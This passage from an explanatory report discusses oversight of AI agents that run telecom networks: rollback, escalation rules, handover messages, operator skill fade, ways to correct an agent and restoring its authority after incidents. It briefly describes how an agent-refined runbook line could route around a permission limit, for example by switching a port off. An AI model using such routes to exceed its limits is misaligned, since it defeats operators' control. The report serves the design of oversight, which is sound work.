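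The agent might also not know whether its last command took effect, because the connection failed before the router responded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrying is safe only if the command never ran, the receiving system recognises duplicates, or repeating the command has no further effect. Setting a routing cost to 1,000 twice is harmless, but resetting a session twice interrupts the customer twice. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point creates a similar risk, since the agent may repeat actions it no longer has a record of. The agent should read the router's current state before it continues.

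Finally, the rollback command itself can fail, and NETCONF has a specific error message for this. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about agents that update themselves, but its advice applies equally to networks. It recommends that rollback be a tested recovery procedure and that operators identify irreversible effects beforehand. Operators could test rollback on laboratory equipment by applying the change, cutting the management connection, waiting for the router to recover, and then comparing the routes and traffic with the originals. Comparing only the configuration text would miss most of the failures above.

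### Does an undo button make people careless?

*GoEX* proposes that people judge the results of a model's actions afterwards and undo the bad ones, instead of checking each action beforehand. This works better for a deleted email than for a live network, where undoing a change doesn't bring back an emergency call that failed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that easy rollback could weaken people's incentive to monitor their agents. An operator could reduce this risk by treating every rollback as an incident that staff must explain, although they might then hesitate to roll back a change.

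### The missing trials

There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer undo effects on outside systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests a reason for this, describing rollback as the hardest type of intervention to support because the software needs saved states and a reversing action for every effect the agent has already had.

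Most existing experiments involve work other than network operations. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both an agent and its working environment to an earlier point and lets the agent remember what went wrong. It cites earlier systems for web browsing and for tasks that researchers can replay. A web page or a folder of files is much easier to restore than a network with customers on it. None of these works reports a trial of stopping an operations agent or undoing its actions on a live network, and the survey by Bilal and colleagues found no independently assessed rollback mechanism. Carriers may have run such trials without publishing them.

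An operator can run its own trial on equipment that carries no customer traffic. The operator could start 30 typical jobs, stop the agent at a random moment in each, and count how often the network ends up in a state that nobody planned for. Even if all 30 stops went well, the true failure rate could be almost 10 per cent.

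## Escalation, taking over by hand and correcting the agent

When a supervisor stops an agent, people have to finish its work. At other times the agent itself has to alert an engineer, which is known as escalation. Either way, the engineer takes over a fault that the agent couldn't fix, on a network the agent may already have changed, and often after weeks with little practice.

### When the agent should call

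Smith and Palin require their agent to call a person in seven situations:

- The language model recommends it.
- The agent has used up its attempts at a repair.
- The agent has reached its hourly limit on repairs and faults remain.
- The proposed action exceeds the permitted risk.
- The routers are recomputing their paths.
- The agent has had to roll back a change.
- Part of the agent has failed.

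They also treat an answer from the model that the software can't read as a request for a person.

Two of these rules need work before an operator can use them. The draft allows three attempts at a repair, but it also requires a rollback and a call whenever a repair brings no improvement. If the agent followed this literally, it would call after its first failed repair, and the limit of three would matter only for attempts that never took effect. The rule about failed parts also has a gap, because the failed part may be the one that sends the calls. The supervision system should therefore page someone when it stops receiving messages from the agent.

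Software can check all but the first of these conditions without relying on the model's judgement. ICON's confidence threshold is less dependable, because agents are often as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents on a large cloud provider's network that combine both approaches, calling a person when confidence is low, when another agent doesn't respond in time, or when the blast radius is too large. Statistical software also flags incidents that differ from known patterns. Malik, who works for Microsoft's cloud networking group, reports that the agents resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood faults on their own, but he doesn't give the number of incidents. An operator can combine the methods safely if low confidence can trigger extra calls but high confidence can never cancel a call that a fixed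 rule requires.

### How many attempts to allow

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 faults a month and each attempt takes five minutes. The first attempt fixes 800 faults, the second fixes 100 more, and the third only 10. An engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to a call and five more to make the repair.

| Attempts before the call | Calls a month | Delay before the call | Total fault time compared with one attempt fewer |
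|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 5 minutes | |
| Two | 100 | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes less |
| Three | 90 | 15 minutes | 300 minutes more |

With these figures, two attempts are best. The second attempt halves the calls and fixes 100 faults 15 minutes sooner than an engineer would, but it delays the other 100 by five minutes. A third prevents only 10 more calls and delays the 90 hardest faults.

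The table assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. Hochstein worries that one could, and that people would then have to separate the original fault from the agent's repairs. For a change that could move traffic, the operator might allow only one attempt. The operator could also send the engineer a silent notice after the first failure and phone after the second.

### What the handover must contain

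Under ICON requirement INT-3, the system must preserve the agent's working context and the full record of its reasoning during an escalation. This record helps with a later investigation, but nobody can read hundreds of steps while customers are losing service. Smith and Palin ask for a shorter message with the problem, the actions taken and their results, the model's analysis, suggested next steps, the state of the device, and the urgency.

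Here is a poor message about an invented fault on path A:

> CRITICAL: Path A is losing packets, and automated repair was unsuccessful. The probable cause is a failing optical part (87% confidence). I recommend moving the remaining traffic to path B and replacing the part. The full log is attached.

It covers most of the required items, and an engineer who followed it would overload path B. A good message about the same fault would be:

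> Path A has lost one packet in 1,000 since 14:10. Connections are slow but working. A decision is needed before 19:00, when evening traffic may overload path B. The agent moved four tenths of A's traffic to B at 14:25, and that change is still in force. At 14:32, A carried 42 Gb/s, B 88 and C 50. Each can carry 100. At 14:33 the agent tried to move another 7 Gb/s from A to C, but the connection failed before the router answered, so we don't know whether the change took effect. We also don't know what is causing the packet loss. The light on A is weak, but another port on the same card also lost packets. The next step is to read the loads on A and C to see whether the last change took effect, and then to check every port on the card. No more traffic should go to B. The agent has been read-only since 14:34. You can log in through the management network.

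The most valuable lines cover the changes still in force and the command whose result is unknown, since the engineer can't see either in the original alarm. Ordinary software should fill in the loads, times and permissions from the records, so that the model writes only the part about the cause.

The engineer should first check that no agent can still change the affected area, including agents that didn't send the handover message. The engineer should then compare the message with readings from the network and stop the harm from spreading. Finding the cause can wait until the network is stable. One named person should decide on changes, because two engineers can make conflicting changes, just as two agents can.

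### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft.

She argued that people lose skills they don't use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after months of monitoring. Yet taking over demands more skill than usual, because something is already wrong and the normal actions may not work. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In plants run by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an engineer woken by an agent at three in the morning doesn't have that time.

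Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. An agent might reset the same failing session every day for a month and call someone only when resets no longer help. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

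Her paper is mostly argument, supported by a few studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Part of it concerns physical control, such as adjusting a valve smoothly, which has little to do with routers. Her points about diagnosis and current knowledge of the system apply more directly to network operations.

### What happens when automation fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. When more of a task was automated, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked but worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

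The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For network operations, this suggests that an engineer who still chooses the repairs will be better prepared to take over than one who only watches an agent make them. But the evidence that this change matters most is thin. Nine of the 18 studies measured how people performed after a breakdown, and apparently only two of those covered the change from analysing to choosing. Most participants were students. The studies also tested people after a short period of automation, so they show a loss of awareness more than a loss of skill.

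Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no lumberjack effect among licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and didn't make them worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the automation supporting the crews kept working. They also point out that the crews' own ratings did fit the effect.

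The objection about the valve is strong. The experiment is good evidence that working automation can help experts with faulty equipment, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the agent itself is wrong or unavailable. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, so the question remains open for network engineers.

### Do engineers who use AI lose skills?

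In the clearest recent experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers were randomly assigned to learn a new programming library with or without AI help. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67 per cent. The largest gap was on debugging, the skill closest to diagnosing a network fault, and the AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the difference. Because the developers were learning something new, the result suggests a risk for junior staff but doesn't prove that experienced engineers forget what they know.

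How people use AI seems to affect how much they learn. Fan's (2026) research review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which people with an AI assistant did better on a later test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts, but participants chose how to use it, and better learners may have chosen explanations. Fan concludes that current evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

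*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer failed attempts. According to Fan's summary, an AI-reliant pattern predicted smaller skill gains for people who let AI replace practice, but not for those who used it alongside practice. The study covers years instead of hours, but it can't prove cause and effect. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported using the debugger less and reading less documentation when they worked with AI, but these reports don't show whether their ability changed.

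None of these studies tested network engineers in an outage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on a wider range of research and states that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. An operator could measure the effect on its own staff by timing them twice a year on the same kinds of practice fault, without the agent.

### Keeping people able to take over

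**Regular manual work.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A carrier could send each engineer one ordinary fault a week to diagnose without help. With eight engineers, that is about 35 of the 1,000 monthly faults in the example above. The agent could diagnose each fault in the background so the engineer can compare the two answers afterwards. No trial has established how much manual work a network engineer needs, so the case for this practice rests on general knowledge of how skills fade.

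Facebook credited drills with its smooth restart after its 2021 outage. Broadcom, which sells network monitoring software, recommends practising failovers, route changes and rollbacks away from the live network. It compares this with aviation, where regulators responded to declining manual skills by requiring simulator training. The advice is sensible, but Broadcom offers no measurements from networks to support it. A useful drill for taking over from an agent would start with a half-finished change and a misleading handover message, because the engineer may receive both.

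Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a dynamic one to learn how to recognise faults that develop over time. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommended training in general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Network operators already have much of the equipment, since engineers can practise on the emulated networks used to test agents. These networks carry little traffic, though, so they are better for practising routing faults than overloads.

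**Access without the agent.** Engineers need their own accounts, a separate route to the devices, and tools that don't depend on the agent or its model. Bainbridge warned that people who are used to computer-generated displays may struggle if these disappear in an emergency. An engineer who has always asked the agent for the load on a network path should know which command shows it. Drills should use this access, because otherwise an expired password may go unnoticed.

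A carrier needs enough engineers at work or on call to take over when the agent fails. Suppose the agent normally fixes 40 faults a night and an engineer would need 30 minutes for each. A night without the agent would mean 20 hours of extra work, or two and a half engineers for an eight-hour shift. Even if half of the faults could wait until morning, the carrier would need more than one engineer in addition to the one who is enough while the agent works. The agent may also fail on the busiest night, for example because the fault that caused the extra work has also cut the agent's connection to its model. The carrier can test its staffing estimate by running the agent in read-only mode for a planned night.

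*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. Rotation could give network engineers both rest and practice if they alternate between supervising agents and working by hand.

### Four ways to correct an agent

A supervisor doesn't always need to take over. In ICON requirement INT-4, Ma and colleagues list four ways to correct an agent that is going wrong. In the original three-path example, they might look like this:

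| Correction | When it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer intent | The agent has misunderstood the goal | "Reduce the loss on A without causing loss on B or C" |
| Added constraint | The goal is right but the plan goes too far | Keep every path below 90 Gb/s |
| Better context | The agent has missing or wrong information | B already carries 60 Gb/s |
| Edited pending action | The plan is nearly right | Move three tenths of A's traffic to B and four tenths to C |

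Some of these corrections are more reliable than others. The model may still draw the wrong conclusion when given clearer intent or better context. Software can enforce a constraint whatever the model writes, and an edited action is exactly what the supervisor specified, although it needs a new test. If a mistake is dangerous, the supervisor should therefore add a constraint even if a better explanation seems to have solved the problem. A supervisor who has to correct the same run twice should probably take over.

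Most corrections are also lost when the run ends. If the agent took B's load from an outdated document, it will repeat the mistake until someone fixes the document. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), an agent worked on every incident at an online data service for eight weeks. It proposed updates to the team's runbook, the written instructions for handling incidents, and the eight on-call engineers reviewed its proposals. Such updates normally had low priority there, so the researchers asked the engineers to respond promptly. A carrier would need to reserve time for this work, or the corrections would sit in a queue while the agent kept using the old instructions.

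### Reviewing the incident and restoring authority

After an incident, ICON lets operators criticise the agent's reasoning, plans and choice of tools, and use this feedback to update its prompts or the rules that limit it. Smith and Palin require a review of the whole framework whenever an agent's actions have had unintended consequences. Only people may write changes to that framework, and the agent may not suggest them.

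Malik, by contrast, lets an agent refine its own operating procedures at the highest of his autonomy levels. The two positions are compatible if procedures and limits are separate, but a procedure can weaken a limit in practice. For example, if an agent isn't allowed to change a port's routing cost, a new runbook line might have it switch the port off instead. Reviewers should check what each new instruction would make the agent do.

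Suppose the review finds that an agent overloaded path B because it never read the load. The operator could have software reject any routing change that lacks a fresh load reading, and remove the agent's permission to change routing costs until that check works. This would be safer than adding "always check the load" to the prompt, because the model might not follow that instruction.

The operator must then retest the agent before restoring its authority. One successful replay of the incident proves little, because the model may behave differently each time. An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of five has an 11 per cent chance of passing ten replays in a row, and about 1 per cent of passing 20. The tests should also include similar faults on other paths, and ordinary jobs that the new rule might have broken.

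An agent can regain authority in steps, first to draft changes, then to make them with approval, and only later to act alone. Malik's system automatically lowers an agent's authority for one type of incident when the agent's failure rate on that type rises, and it can restrict the whole system to giving advice. To regain a level, the agent must show good results over a minimum period. Treating each type of incident separately is sensible because a routing mistake is weak evidence about the agent's ability to reset a session.

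Finally, the review should identify what the operator can change, rather than end with "user error", as Amazon did with Kiro, or "agent error". Either label may be true, but people and models will both make mistakes again. In the path B case, useful findings would be that the agent could change a routing cost without a load reading, that the approval form left out path B, and that nothing reversed the change when packets began to drop. Each of these problems has an owner who can fix it, and the fix can be tested. Managers can deal with any carelessness separately. If the review looks for someone to blame, engineers will have good reason to leave out the details that would prevent the next outage.
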